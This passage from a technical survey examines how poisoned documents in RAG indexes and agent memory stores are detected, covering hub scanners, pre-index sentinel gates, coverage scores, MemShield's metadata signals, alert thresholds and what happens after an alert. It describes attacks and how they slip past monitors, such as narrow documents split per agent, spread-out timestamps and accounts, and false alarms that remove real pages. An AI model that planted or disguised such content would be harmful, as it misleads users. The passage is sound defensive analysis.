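One published remedy is to set a minimum for the denominator. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) does this in a related score, with a minimum of 1/n for n queries. A document's hub rate is the number of queries that retrieve it divided by n, so when the median and the MAD are both zero, the z-score equals that number. Consistent with this, a typical natural hub in the paper's corpus appeared in the results of 0.11% of 5,571 queries, about six, and had a z-score of 6.0. Reading that score as six standard deviations would greatly exaggerate how unusual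 the document is.

More queries would solve the problem, but with a million passages and k = 20, at least 25,000 are needed before half the passages can appear even once. The real number would be much higher because natural hubs fill a disproportionate share of the results. An operator could also replace the z-score with a threshold on the count.

A second weakness of the audit is that its million passages contained no planted hubs. The 99th percentile of clean scores was 2.3 and the 99.9th was 5.0, whereas planted hubs scored 13 to 17, so Habler and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 10 would separate the two. But the planted hubs got those scores in the collections of 5,000 items. A hub aimed at all queries would probably stand out even more in a large collection, where most documents are hardly ever retrieved.

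### Scanning one domain at a time

To catch hubs restricted to one topic, the scanner can group queries into domains, using stored metadata or clustering, and calculate a document's hub rate in each. It flags a document whose rate in one domain is far above its rate elsewhere. It also computes a Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly a document's appearances are spread across domains and approaches 1 when nearly all of them come from a single domain.

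Habler and colleagues tested this by adding ten malicious hubs, aimed at particular domains, to a collection with 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries. A scan over all the queries found none of the malicious hubs, because harmless ones filled all ten places on the review list. When they limited the queries to the targeted domain, the scanner found every malicious hub.

The first scan had also ranked the malicious hubs near the top. Its AUC was 0.995, so on average about 0.5% of the other items outranked a malicious hub. In a collection of 5,000, that is about 25 items, including most or all of the 15 harmless hubs. A reviewer who read the top 50 would probably have found many of the malicious ones. Habler and colleagues make the same point and call the problem budget saturation. For the second scan, the researchers also knew which domain to scan, which an operator would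 not. Food-101 has 101 domains, so reviewing ten items from each would mean reviewing 1,010 items.

### Checking a document before it enters

These scans happen after the document is in the index. If a shop scans every Sunday night, a hub added on Monday morning can mislead customers for almost a week. Pathak and Sharma call this interval the exposure window. Their June 2026 paper applies the same idea before the system makes a document searchable, which closes the window for the hubs the method can recognise.

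Their gate keeps a fixed set of M test queries, called sentinels. For each sentinel q, it stores the similarity τ of the text currently in kth place. A new document d would enter that sentinel's results only if it scored above τ, so its expected hub rate is

h(d) = (1/M) Σ_q 1[ sim(d, q) > τ_q ]

In the laptop example, the warranty page ranked third before the forum post arrived. Its similarity of 0.64 is τ for the question about laptop returns. The forum post scored 0.94, so it would enter the top three, and the gate would count 1 for that sentinel. The gate repeats the comparison for every sentinel, admits the document if h(d) is no higher than a limit θ, and otherwise holds it for review.

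Pathak and Sharma tested the gate on 100,000 finance and biomedical documents, with 5,571 sentinels and k = 10. They set θ to 0.0007, or about four sentinels, so that the gate would stop 1% of a random sample of ordinary documents. The average document appears for 0.56 sentinels, close to the 0.5 in the worked baseline above.

At the main setting, the gate stopped every planted hub, whether aimed at all queries or at one topic. None of the sentinel queries were among those the attacker had used. Cisco's scanner did equally well on the same data, but only after the hubs were in the index. Hubs made of actual text were harder to stop than hubs made of freely chosen embeddings. The gate caught an average of 91% of the text hubs over five runs, and 79% in the worst run.

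Pathak and Sharma also tried topic hubs that appeared for fewer queries in order to be harder to detect. At the main setting, such a hub appeared for 59% of the queries on its topic and 6.6% of all queries. When the overall rate fell to 1.1%, the hub still appeared for 25% of the queries on its topic, and the gate stopped 92.5% of these hubs. Hubs with less reach than that were harder to catch but would do little harm. The gate stopped only 35.5% of those that appeared for 7% of the queries on their topic. With e5-large, one of the five embedding models tested, the gate stopped at best 58% of topic hubs, so an operator would have to test the gate on the model in use.

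The gate is fast, accounting for 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds it took to add a document. The system keeps a short list of the documents closest to each sentinel and updates it whenever a document arrives or leaves, so the check did not slow down as the corpus grew over the range tested. Recomputing every threshold took between 0.56 and 4.2 seconds, depending on corpus size. Most production systems search with approximate indexes, and using one changed 1.2% of the gate's decisions, none of them for a planted hub.

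A gate cannot replace periodic scans. It checks each document once, against one set of sentinels, and users may ask about subjects the sentinels don't cover. With the sentinels in this experiment, the gate's score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with a full count over all the queries. Using every query as a sentinel raised this to 0.98. A document that barely missed the results when it arrived may enter them later if an editor deletes the pages that ranked above it. Pathak and Sharma keep a periodic scan as a backstop. They leave out of scope both poisoning of a single question and attacks that spread their effect over several documents, none of which stands out.

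### Does checking by topic add anything?

Pathak and Sharma also built a version of the gate that computes a separate score for each of 500 topics. They report that it adds nothing beyond the single overall score. Habler and colleagues, by contrast, went from finding no malicious hubs to finding all of them once they scanned by domain.

Pathak and Sharma's evidence supports the claim that checking by topic had no reliable benefit, but "nothing" is slightly too strong. Over five runs, it raised the share of hubs stopped by at most 6.5 percentage points in one run, 2.5 in another and zero in the other three. Against the harder text-based hubs, it did worse than the overall gate by about 6 points on average. With one embedding model, it also stopped 33% of harmless overview and definition passages.

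They attribute this to geometry: embeddings from most models lie in a narrow cone, so the centre of any one topic points in roughly the same direction as the centre of all queries. A document that moves closer to one topic's queries also moves closer to the rest, so it can't become prominent in that topic without raising its overall retrieval count. They suggest that domain scans helped Habler and colleagues because the domains in that test were isolated from one another.

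A simpler explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Habler and colleagues ranked the documents and reviewed the top ten, so a malicious hub could be missed if other documents scored higher. Their overall scan still had an AUC of 0.995, which means it scored malicious hubs above almost all other documents. Pathak and Sharma stop every document above a fixed limit, however many there are. Their limit of four is also low enough that the overall gate works much like a check by topic. With 5,571 sentinels and 500 topics, the average topic has about 11 sentinels, so a document retrieved for half of them would exceed the limit even if no other query retrieved it.

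Scanning by domain is therefore most useful when an operator can review only a short list, and less useful when every document over a low threshold is quarantined. In a set of COVID-19 documents with only 50 queries, an effective topic hub kept a low overall count and got past both versions of the gate. The topic version did worse there because the legitimate documents were also concentrated on a few queries, which raised the level that counted as normal.

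### Retrieval Concentration Monitoring

This is the monitor that the researchers behind the Semantic Norm Drift attack built to detect it. It looks for documents that unlike queries have in common, and its measure is Wide Retrieval Coverage (WRC):

WRC(m) = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} dist(qᵢ, qⱼ) × 1[ m is in the top k for both qᵢ and qⱼ ]

Here m is a stored document, n is the number of queries, and dist is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity. The sum adds up the distances between every pair of queries that both retrieve m. A document that only one query retrieves scores 0, one that two nearly identical queries retrieve scores close to 0, and one that every query retrieves scores the average distance between the queries. Unlike a plain count, the score doesn't rise just because the same question retrieves a document repeatedly.

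The researchers report that planted documents scored 1.544 in the finance tests and 1.485 in the health-record tests, while benign documents scored 0. They set the threshold at 1.4848 and report an AUC of 1, which means the scores separated the two groups perfectly.

The printed formula cannot produce a score of 1.544. The sum of three query embeddings of length 1 has a squared length of 3 plus twice the sum of their three pairwise cosines. A squared length can't be negative, so the cosines sum to at least −1.5. Their average is therefore at least −0.5, and the average cosine distance is at most 1.5. Even a score of 1.485 would require the three embeddings to point almost as far apart as possible, which is implausible for queries from agents that all ask about the same company's policies. The paper's appendix repeats the formula unchanged, and the project's web page has no correction. One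 possible cause, which only the code could confirm, is that the calculation counted each pair twice but divided as if it had counted each pair once. The true averages would then be about 0.77 and 0.74, which are believable distances between related questions.

A scaling mistake would not affect the separation, since the benign documents scored exactly 0. The result is weaker because the test was small, with 18 planted documents and eight benign ones. Each benign document appeared for at most one of the three queries, which guarantees a score of 0. The test included no benign document that two of the agents had good reason to retrieve, such as a general data-protection policy, which would have scored above 0.

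The published threshold of 1.4848 is also too high. If only two of the three queries retrieve a document, just one pair contributes to the average, so the score is at most 0.67, or 1.33 if the published scores are double what they should be. Both are below the threshold. Yet of the 37 attack documents that the paper lists individually, 13 appeared for only two of the three queries and still made one agent's output break the rules. The monitor would miss all 13 at the published threshold but catch them at one just above 0.

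The researchers argue that an attacker can't evade the monitor without weakening the attack. They tested this by narrowing each of five planted documents in five ways, making 25 variants. In 11 of them, the score fell below the threshold and the attack stopped working. Across all 25, the fall in score correlated with the fall in attack success at 0.858, and the researchers say that no variant got below the threshold and kept its effect. Their table is hard to reconcile with this last claim. For one of the five ways of narrowing, the average score fell, but the table counts no variant in which the score and the success rate both fell. By that count, at least one variant's score must have fallen without any fall in its success rate.

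The argument covers only a single planted document. The researchers concede that several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent, would keep every score below the threshold while the harm continued. This takes an attacker more work, but a monitor that scores documents one by one cannot connect them.

### Documents that many queries should retrieve

Companies have pages that answer many different questions. A shop's contact page, for example, is relevant to returns, repairs, deliveries and complaints, so a monitor that counts how often each page is retrieved may flag it. Pathak and Sharma measured how often their gate flags harmless documents by running four groups of them through it.

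| Harmless documents | Number tested | Share the gate stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews and definitions from the corpus | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Random documents from the corpus | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia passages on other subjects | 1,500 | 0% |
| Natural hubs (the 1% of documents with the most appearances) | 1,000 | 86.2% |

The first row shows that a passage covering a subject in general terms is no more likely to be a hub than a random one, so glossaries and introductions are mostly safe from the gate. But the gate stopped 94% of natural hubs in a second corpus, which consisted of general web text.

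Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count can't separate natural hubs from malicious ones and that tuning is not the reason, but their results suggest that tuning explains much of the problem. They set the limit to stop about 1% of ordinary documents, those that the most queries would retrieve. Natural hubs are defined as the 1% that the most queries retrieve, so the gate was almost bound to stop them. 99% of the natural hubs appeared for at most 0.29% of the sentinels, about 16 queries, whereas the malicious topic hubs at the main setting averaged 6.6%, or roughly 370. A limit somewhat above 0.29% would have admitted nearly all the natural hubs and still stopped hubs of that strength. It would also have let through more of the quiet topic hubs, some of which were already getting past the lower limit.

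No limit removes the overlap completely, so someone has to examine the flagged documents. In Cisco's announcement of the scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend checking each one for malicious content. This works if the document contains an obvious command, but most of the policy-styled documents in the Semantic Norm Drift experiment passed all four safety classifiers. Pathak and Sharma suggest looking at where the document came from. They also show that source can't be the only test, because rejecting every document from an untrusted source would block more than 1% of harmless documents unless at least 99% of the harmless ones came from sources already marked as trusted.

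The shop would do better to use both. If staff wrote the contact page and expect many different queries to retrieve it, the owner can approve it once and stop the alerts. The approval should cover only the text as it stood that day, because anyone who can edit an approved hub can reach the same queries without having to build a hub of their own.

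## How can a monitor tell that one source has filled the results of a single query?

A count across queries misses texts aimed at a single question, such as those in *PoisonedRAG*. To catch them, a monitor has to examine the results of each query separately. The simplest measure is the largest share that comes from one source:

share(r) = max_s |{ i : source(i) = s }| / k

The monitor counts how many of the k texts retrieved for a query came from each source, then divides the largest count by k. A dominance alert would fire when this share exceeds a limit, such as 0.5.

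"Source" can mean the document, the writer or the channel the text came through, such as the staff website or the public forum. The table shows four sets of results that the electronics shop might get at k = 5, assuming a different employee wrote each staff page.

| Retrieved texts | Largest share by document | By writer | By channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chunks of a laptop manual, one staff page | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
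| Three false forum posts from one account, two staff pages | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Three false forum posts from three accounts, two staff pages | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Five staff pages | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The manual sets off a false alarm whether the shop counts results by writer or by channel, because the shop's software cuts the long manual into hundreds of chunks and a question about replacing the battery should retrieve several of them. Counting by writer misses the attacker with three accounts, since each account has only one text in the results. Counting by channel catches that attacker but also flags the five staff pages, which the shop wants its agent to read.

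### How large a share is harmful?

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five texts aimed at each query in two public collections, one of scientific papers and one on nutrition and medicine. Across three retrieval methods, the planted texts took an average of 3.6 to 5 of the top ten places. Even if one account had supplied them all, its average share of the top ten would not exceed a limit of 0.5.

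On the scientific collection, a single planted text was enough to enter the top ten for every query. Adding more planted texts mainly pushed out relevant documents. With a retriever that combined keyword and semantic search, 66% of queries had at least one relevant document in the top ten before the attack. This fell to 65% with one planted text, 59% with three and 55% with five.

A much smaller share can still make many answers wrong. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted three false statements in an agent's memory for each of 120 questions, and the agent retrieved 15 entries per question. The false statements made up 20% of the retrieved context, but one of them ranked first for every question, and the agent's accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. An alert would need a threshold below 20% to catch this, and legitimate manuals would constantly trigger it.

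Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved context that untrusted channels may occupy, but has not built or tested this. The cap would not penalise the shop's own staff, provided the trust labels are correct. In this experiment, however, a 20% cap would have admitted all three false statements, and even a cap of one result would have admitted the one that ranked first.

Sung and colleagues tested a related remedy, maximal marginal relevance, which reorders results to reduce repetition. It did not change the share of queries exposed to planted text, partly because the method always keeps the most relevant text and a query counts as exposed if even one planted text appears in its top ten results.

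### What MemShield looks for

If one person plants three forum posts from three accounts, the posts may still enter an agent's memory store within minutes of each other or during the same session. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), a workshop paper from Samsung Semiconductor India Research at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses such traces to detect coordinated poisoning.

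Deshmukh and Das assume an attacker who can add entries to the memory, either directly or by sending queries that lead the agent to write them. The attacker can't delete entries, read other users' entries or alter the embedding model. In the workshop abstract, they say this could, for example, be someone who controls a few user accounts, an upstream feed or a compromised internal writer.

The retriever returns a batch of the four closest entries (k = 4). Each entry's metadata includes its writer w, the time t it was written, and a context tag c, such as the session it came from. MemShield is meant for attacks that place at least two planted entries in the batch, where the planted entries share writers, were written close together in time and reuse a context tag.

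MemShield's structural detector computes three features from the metadata, each between 0 and 1:

- **Closeness in time:** φ₂ = |{(i, j) : i < j, |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ Δ}| / (k(k − 1)/2). This is the share of all pairs of entries whose times differ by no more than Δ.
- **Shared writers:** φ₃ = 1 − (number of different writers)/k.
- **Shared context:** φ₄ = max_c |{i : cᵢ = c}| / k. This is the largest-share measure applied to context tags.

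Deshmukh and colleagues dropped a fourth feature, φ₁, based on average similarity, because the retriever already ranks by similarity. A logistic function turns the other three into a score between 0 and 1:

s(r) = σ(β₂φ̃₂ + β₃φ̃₃ + β₄φ̃₄ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The presentation doesn't define the tildes, but they probably mean that the features are rescaled first. The weights β are learned from data. Shared context has the largest weight (1.4 to 1.5), followed by closeness in time (1.2 to 1.4) and shared writers (0.8 to 0.9). The detector flags a batch whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores for clean batches, so by design it flags about 5% of clean ones.

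Unlike the methods above, the detector described in *GuardRAG* (2026) reads the entries. It compares the retrieved passages and looks for a group that closely resemble one another.

### Four entries about a sandwich

Deshmukh and colleagues illustrate the score with the question of whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. The correct answer is no, but the answer in three of the four retrieved entries is yes. One account wrote all three in the same session, at 14:32:01, 14:32:03 and 14:32:05. The fourth entry is a genuine definition from another writer, dated March 2024.

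The four entries form six pairs. The three planted entries were written seconds apart and make up three of those pairs, so φ₂ = 3/6 = 0.50. Two writers produced the four entries, so φ₃ = 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. Three of the four entries share a tag, so φ₄ = 3/4 = 0.75. The published score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the detector flags the batch.

The presentation doesn't give the constant b or the weights used in this example. With the weights learned for the Mistral-7B model, unscaled features and b = 0, the weighted sum is 1.4 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.75 = 2.275, and σ(2.275) = 0.907. That rounds to the published score, though the match could be a coincidence.

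The detector would also flag three chunks of the shop's legitimate laptop manual if they replaced the three planted entries. The shop's software stored the chunks within seconds of each other, under one writer and one upload job, so the three features have the same values as before and the score is again 0.91. A customer who tells an assistant about several preferences in one sitting would produce much the same pattern.

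Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that the approach also works for chat histories, tool logs and RAG with several sources, but an operator should first test it on clean data of the same kind. On their overall coordination index, clean batches averaged about 0.18 and poisoned ones 0.74, so most clean batches in their tests probably mixed entries from different writers and dates.

### Results in 48 settings

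In the full system, any batch that the structural detector doesn't flag goes to a language model judge, which rates each entry separately as malicious or benign. The system flags the batch if any entry's rating exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold by conformal calibration, which uses a sample of clean data to limit false alarms.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested all 48 combinations of four language models, three embedding models and four datasets. Each combination, or cell, had 30 clean batches and 60 poisoned ones. Recall is the share of poisoned batches flagged.

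| Language model | Recall, judge alone | Recall, structural detector alone | Recall, both | False positive rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.122 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.094 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.064 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.096 |

The judge failed in two ways. Mistral-7B gave such high ratings that calibration raised the threshold to the maximum, which no rating could exceed. Llama-3.1-70B was well calibrated but rarely rated an individual entry as malicious, even though it was the largest of the four models.

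Adding the judge to the structural detector did not raise recall, to two decimal places, but it added false alarms. With the Mistral judge, the combined false-alarm rate was 0.064, which must come from the structural detector alone because that judge never flagged anything. With the other three models, the combined rate was 0.094 to 0.122. The measured average was 0.096, which is above the bound of about 0.082 that the abstract says the result is within, and that bound applies only to the judge.

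The structural detector caught 73% of attacks with two planted entries, 93% with three and all with four or more. If these figures come from the same set-up as the table, an average recall of 0.99 is possible only if most poisoned batches held at least four planted entries. When k = 4, such a batch contains no honest entries. Simply counting the writers in each batch might have caught many of these attacks too, but the presentation doesn't include that comparison.

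### The saving in judge calls

Deshmukh and colleagues report that the full system made 67.8% fewer judge calls than one that sends every entry to the judge. Most of this saving comes from the mix of batches in the test. According to the published algorithm, a batch skips the judge only if the structural detector flags it, so even the clean batches that the system eventually accepts go to the judge.

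In each cell, 60 of the 90 batches were poisoned. The structural detector flagged about 59 of these and perhaps two clean ones, so about 61 of the 90 batches (68%) skipped the judge. In a working service, where nearly every query is clean, only about 5% or 6% would skip it. The structural detector alone would need no model calls, and in these tests it caught just as many poisoned batches.

### When the attacker knows the signals

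Deshmukh and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers. Recall fell to 0.87 when the planted entries were no longer close together in time, and to 0.73 when they no longer shared a writer. When attackers removed all three signals, it fell to 0.47. Hiding the shared writer lowered recall more than spreading out the times, which is odd because shared writers have the smallest weight in the score. The 0.47 is not far above the judge's average of 0.38, so the judge may account for much of it.

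According to the presentation, an attack without any of the three signals reduces to the single-entry case, which MemShield does not try to cover. The metadata does look the same as in that case, but the harm can be greater, because several planted entries with no shared metadata can still take most of the places in the results. Removing the signals requires more accounts and more patience from the attacker, but the threat model already includes attackers with a few accounts.

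Attackers also gain from looking like several independent sources. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave a model ten passages, six of which supported the same false answer. The model gave that answer 4.0% of the time when the six were near-identical copies and 22.8% of the time when each was worded differently.

Measures of coordination depend on several entries sharing a writer, a time or a tag, so they cannot detect a single poisoned entry. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) cites an AgentPoison result in which one planted entry in a store of about 23,000 was enough for 62% of attacks to succeed. The attacks in *One Shot Dominance* and in Ahad and colleagues' policy documents each rely on one text.

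Longer result lists weaken the signals too. When three of four results are planted, pairs of planted entries make up half of all pairs, but when three of 15 are planted, as in Karunanidhi's experiment, they make up only 3 of 105. Deshmukh and colleagues report stable recall for k between 2 and 6, well below 15.

### How much the tests can support

With 30 clean batches in a cell, one extra false alarm changes the false positive rate by 3.3 percentage points. The rate exceeded the target of 0.10 in 23 of the 48 cells, and Deshmukh and colleagues recommend recalibrating with at least 200 clean batches. The structural detector's score uses no language model, so changing the language model largely repeats the same test. The 48 cells include only 12 combinations of dataset and embedding model, so they provide less evidence for this detector than 48 independent tests would.

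The slides list two attacks, while the abstract mentions 12. The workshop's page, FAGEN's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026), describes a non-archival venue for papers of up to eight pages, so these are early results and not a sound basis for setting a production threshold.

### Who really wrote it?

Both MemShield and the largest share depend on metadata that many stores don't keep or record in a misleading way. If the shop's crawler saves pages from 50 manufacturers and records itself as the writer, all the pages appear to come from one source. A personal assistant has a similar problem, because one user and one agent write nearly everything in its memory.

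A monitor can also mistake one source for several. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that several agents can summarise, translate or criticise the same source, and their outputs can return to the system looking unrelated. If three agents each summarised the same false forum post, they would leave three memory entries under three names. This can happen without an attacker. A monitor could count the entries as one source only if each summary recorded the post it came from.

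Sharma proposes that a trusted server sign each entry's content, session and timestamp when the system stores it. This would stop someone with access to the database from inserting unsigned entries or changing those details later. MemShield would also need the writer's identity in the signed record. But a legitimate user can still store a falsehood and receive a valid signature for it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes the same point about a hijacked plugin with write permission, whose entries carry valid signatures and can look normal. If that plugin already writes most of the store's entries, a high share of a query's results would not be unusual for it.

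## Where should the alert threshold be set, and what should follow an alert?

A monitor such as HubScan or MemShield outputs a score, and the operator has to decide how high it may go before the system reacts. There appears to be no published recommendation for the maximum percentage of retrieved context that one source may supply in production.

The nearest thing to a recommended threshold is Cisco's advice to investigate any document that its hub scanner scores above 10. Habler and colleagues treat scores below 5 as clean and give no advice about scores from 5 to 10. The cut-off applies only to that scanner's combined score with the same checks switched on, because adding the optional domain check, which has a default weight of 0.5, would change the totals.

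### Why a fixed percentage does not carry over

If a rule lets one source supply no more than half of a query's results, two passages from the same source break it at k = 3, but it takes six at k = 10. Small values of k also make a percentage limit look more precise than it is. With three results, the largest share can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so limits of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same effect.

Chunk size matters just as much. Suppose the battery chapter in the electronics shop's laptop manual is 1,000 words long. If the shop stores it as one chunk, it can take only one of the five places, a share of 0.2. If the shop splits it into 200-word chunks, it can take all five, a share of 1.0, even though the text and the question are the same.

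A document's average number of appearances across queries falls as the corpus grows, because more documents share the same total. With 10,000 queries and k = 5, ten appearances is average in a corpus of 5,000 documents but 200 times the average in a corpus of a million.

Ahad and colleagues' threshold of 1.4848 for Wide Retrieval Coverage depends closely on one test. They placed it just below the lowest score of any planted document, although they report that any threshold between 0 and 1.485 would have worked equally well. The score also depends on the distances between the agents' queries, so it would change with a different embedding model or set of agents.

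### A percentile of clean traffic

An operator can instead derive the threshold from the system's own data, as MemShield's structural detector does with the 95th percentile of clean scores.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, set thresholds by percentile in a filter called RAGuard. It splits each retrieved text in two and measures the perplexity of each half, meaning how badly a language model predicts its words. It then compares the text with a random sample of 1,000 texts from the corpus. RAGuard flags the text if the difference in perplexity between its halves falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of the sample, or if either the higher perplexity or the text's similarity to the query falls in the top 2.5%. These tests could flag up to 10% of ordinary texts if no text fails more than one. With no attack under way, RAGuard flagged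 2.3% to 6.3% of texts on five collections.

The choice of sample also matters for the similarity test. In Natural Questions, the most similar 2.5% of the collection is about 67,000 texts. RAGuard retrieves the 15 most similar texts for a question, so a threshold taken from random texts should flag nearly all of them. The reported false positive rate of 4.3% can't come from the rule as printed, so the experiments probably used a different reference. Operators should compare retrieved texts with other retrieved texts, not with the whole corpus.

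Some evidence suggests that a threshold set at a percentile of random texts does not reliably flag the expected share of clean texts. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a perplexity threshold at the 90th percentile of 1,000 random texts, which should flag about 10% of clean texts. Under the same attack, it flagged 0% of clean texts on Natural Questions, 18.1% on HotpotQA and 8.3% on MS-MARCO. These figures are rough, since elsewhere in the same results a higher threshold flagged more clean texts than a lower one.

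### A fixed alert budget

With a fixed budget, as in the HubScan tests, the number of alerts depends on how much time reviewers have. A person checks the highest-scoring documents until the budget runs out, so the workload is known in advance and nobody has to decide what score counts as abnormal.

A percentage budget sends the same share of passages for review even when none are poisoned. In Cisco's audit of a million clean passages, a budget of 0.1% sent 1,000 harmless passages for review, whereas the cut-off of 10 would have sent none. The budget also grows with the corpus, although an attacker may need no more planted documents in a large corpus than in a small one. It makes more sense to set the budget at the number of documents a reviewer can read each week, and to record the score of the last one reviewed so that a sudden rise is visible.

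### Split-conformal calibration

Split-conformal calibration adds a mathematical guarantee to a percentile threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues use it for MemShield's language model judge. A batch's score M is the highest rating the judge gives any entry in it. They score N clean batches and set the threshold τ near the top of those scores.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new clean batch and the N calibration batches could equally well have arrived in any order. The new batch's score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, and the bound is

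Pr(M > τ, given a clean batch) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

With a target α of 0.05 and N = 30 clean batches, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 0.082. The second term covers rounding, because the threshold is set at one of the 30 clean scores. A new clean batch exceeds the highest score with probability 1/31 (3.2%) and the second highest with probability 2/31 (6.5%), so a rate of exactly 5% isn't available. With 200 clean batches, the bound falls to about 0.055.

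The bound is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so it doesn't guarantee the false positive rate for any one sample. If the threshold is the second-highest score in a sample of 30 batches, the judge's actual false positive rate will exceed 10% for roughly 18% of such samples, even when every assumption holds. With 200 batches and the same 5% target, it will exceed 10% for fewer than 1% of samples.

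The bound covers only the judge, so MemShield as a whole could flag about 13% of clean batches without violating it. Exchangeability can also fail. If the shop uploads 40 new manuals, for example, next week's clean results may not resemble last month's, and the operator has to calibrate again.

Finally, the bound promises nothing about catching attacks. MemShield's Mistral judge satisfied it by never flagging anything.

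### What share of alerts will be true?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when poisoning is rare. The share of alerts that are true is

true alerts / all alerts = (recall × P) / (recall × P + FPR × C)

where P is the number of poisoned items, C the number of clean ones and FPR the false positive rate. The table sets two test results beside two illustrations. The illustrations assume ten poisoned items and are not measurements of any real system.

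| Case | Poisoned items | Alerts | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HubScan test: about 5,000 items, 0.2% budget | 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Illustration: 1,000,000 documents, 0.2% budget | 10 | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% |
| MemShield test: 30 clean batches, 60 poisoned | 60 | about 62 | about 59 | 95% |
| Illustration: 10,000 clean queries, 10 poisoned | 10 | about 970 | about 10 | 1% |

In the second row, the scanner finds the same nine documents as in the first, but a reviewer has to read 2,000 documents to find them, which takes 100 hours at three minutes each. In the last row, MemShield's 9.6% false positive rate produces 960 false flags on 10,000 clean queries.

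The false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alerts in the last row to be true. Showing at the usual 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low takes about 3,000 clean queries with no false flags. MemShield's tests had 30 clean batches in each setting.

The operator can shorten the list by grouping alerts by document instead of by query. Many of the 960 flags may come from the same few manuals, and a reviewer would then have to judge each manual only once.

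### What the system can do after an alert

| Response | If the alert is right | If the alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | The false answer still goes out | The user notices nothing |
| Down-weight the text | The text may still be retrieved | A good text may drop out of the results |
| Drop it and retrieve again | The model answers from other texts | One answer loses a good passage |
| Quarantine the document | Later queries are protected too | Every query loses the document |
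| Decline to answer | The user gets no false answer | The user gets no answer |
| Send it to a person | The reviewer may find the cause | The user waits and the reviewer loses time |

Habler and colleagues suggest down-weighting a flagged document by subtracting a penalty from its similarity score. In the shop's example, the penalty would have to exceed 0.30 to push the false forum post (0.94) below the warranty page (0.64) and out of the top three. Down-weighting does little when few legitimate texts match a question, and targeted poisoning exploits such questions.

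RAGuard retrieves three times as many texts as the model needs, removes any it flags, and passes the best k of the rest to the model. If it has removed them all, it searches again more widely. This approach works only while clean texts remain. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy fell once there were more than seven planted texts per question, because most questions had no more than five relevant clean texts in the collection.

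The same researchers measured how wrongly removing clean texts affects accuracy, using TrustRAG, a rival filter that clusters the retrieved texts. Without an attack, TrustRAG removed 20.5% of clean texts on Natural Questions, 47.2% on MS-MARCO and 33.1% on HotpotQA. The system then answered 74.2%, 90.6% and 86.5% of questions correctly, compared with 99.8% to 100% under RAGuard. The near-perfect scores are surprising, since Zou and colleagues' system answered only 70% to 83% of the same questions correctly without an attack. Natural Questions lost the smallest share of texts but had the lowest accuracy, which suggests that which texts a filter removes matters more than how many.

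Declining to answer after an alert is the safest response when a wrong answer could injure someone or cost a lot of money. It would be a poor default for a shop, because a monitor with a 9.6% false positive rate would turn away nearly one honest customer in ten. It would also help attackers who want to make the system refuse, which is a recognised type of poisoning attack.

An alert should show the reviewer who uploaded the document, when, and which queries retrieve it, because a reviewer who only reads the text may well approve it. Ahad and colleagues accepted a machine-generated policy into their attack set only if three people, who believed they were vetting documents for a compliance library, rated its plausibility at least 3.5 out of 5 on average.

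Each response to an alert can have its own threshold. The shop could log any text that scores above a low threshold, drop it from a single answer if it scores above a higher one, and quarantine a document only after someone has confirmed that it caused harm.

### False alarms as an attack

If the system removes documents automatically, an attacker's document may not need to outrank the legitimate ones. Suppose a false alarm removes the shop's laptop returns policy. The top three results are now the forum post, the phone returns policy and the warranty page. Only the forum post covers laptop returns, and it gives the false figure of 90 days.

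How easily an attacker could cause false alarms depends on what the monitor measures. Anyone who can send queries can influence a count taken from live traffic. A test for near-identical texts can flag a legitimate page once copies of it exist elsewhere in the corpus. High-scoring but harmless documents can also fill a fixed review budget, as they did in Cisco's domain test. The adaptive attacks that Deshmukh and colleagues tried all aimed to avoid detection, so their results don't show how often attempts to cause false alarms would succeed.

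Automatic removal creates most of this risk. Counting only the operator's own test queries would keep outsiders from inflating the counts, and requiring a person's approval before any staff page leaves the index would protect the returns policy. A quarantine that keeps the document and its history also makes a mistake easier to undo.

### Confirming the cause by removing documents

A high score shows that a document is unusual, not that it did any harm. Counterfactual Composition Testing, the diagnostic method that Ahad and colleagues propose, checks for harm directly. It needs a clear test of what went wrong, such as a forbidden customer number in a report, and proceeds as follows:

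1. Run the agents three times with the full store. If fewer than two runs produce the violation, stop, because there is no repeatable harm to explain.
2. Rank the stored documents by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the top document and run the agents three more times. If the violation is gone from at least two of the runs, name that document as the cause.
4. Otherwise put the document back and repeat with the next one.

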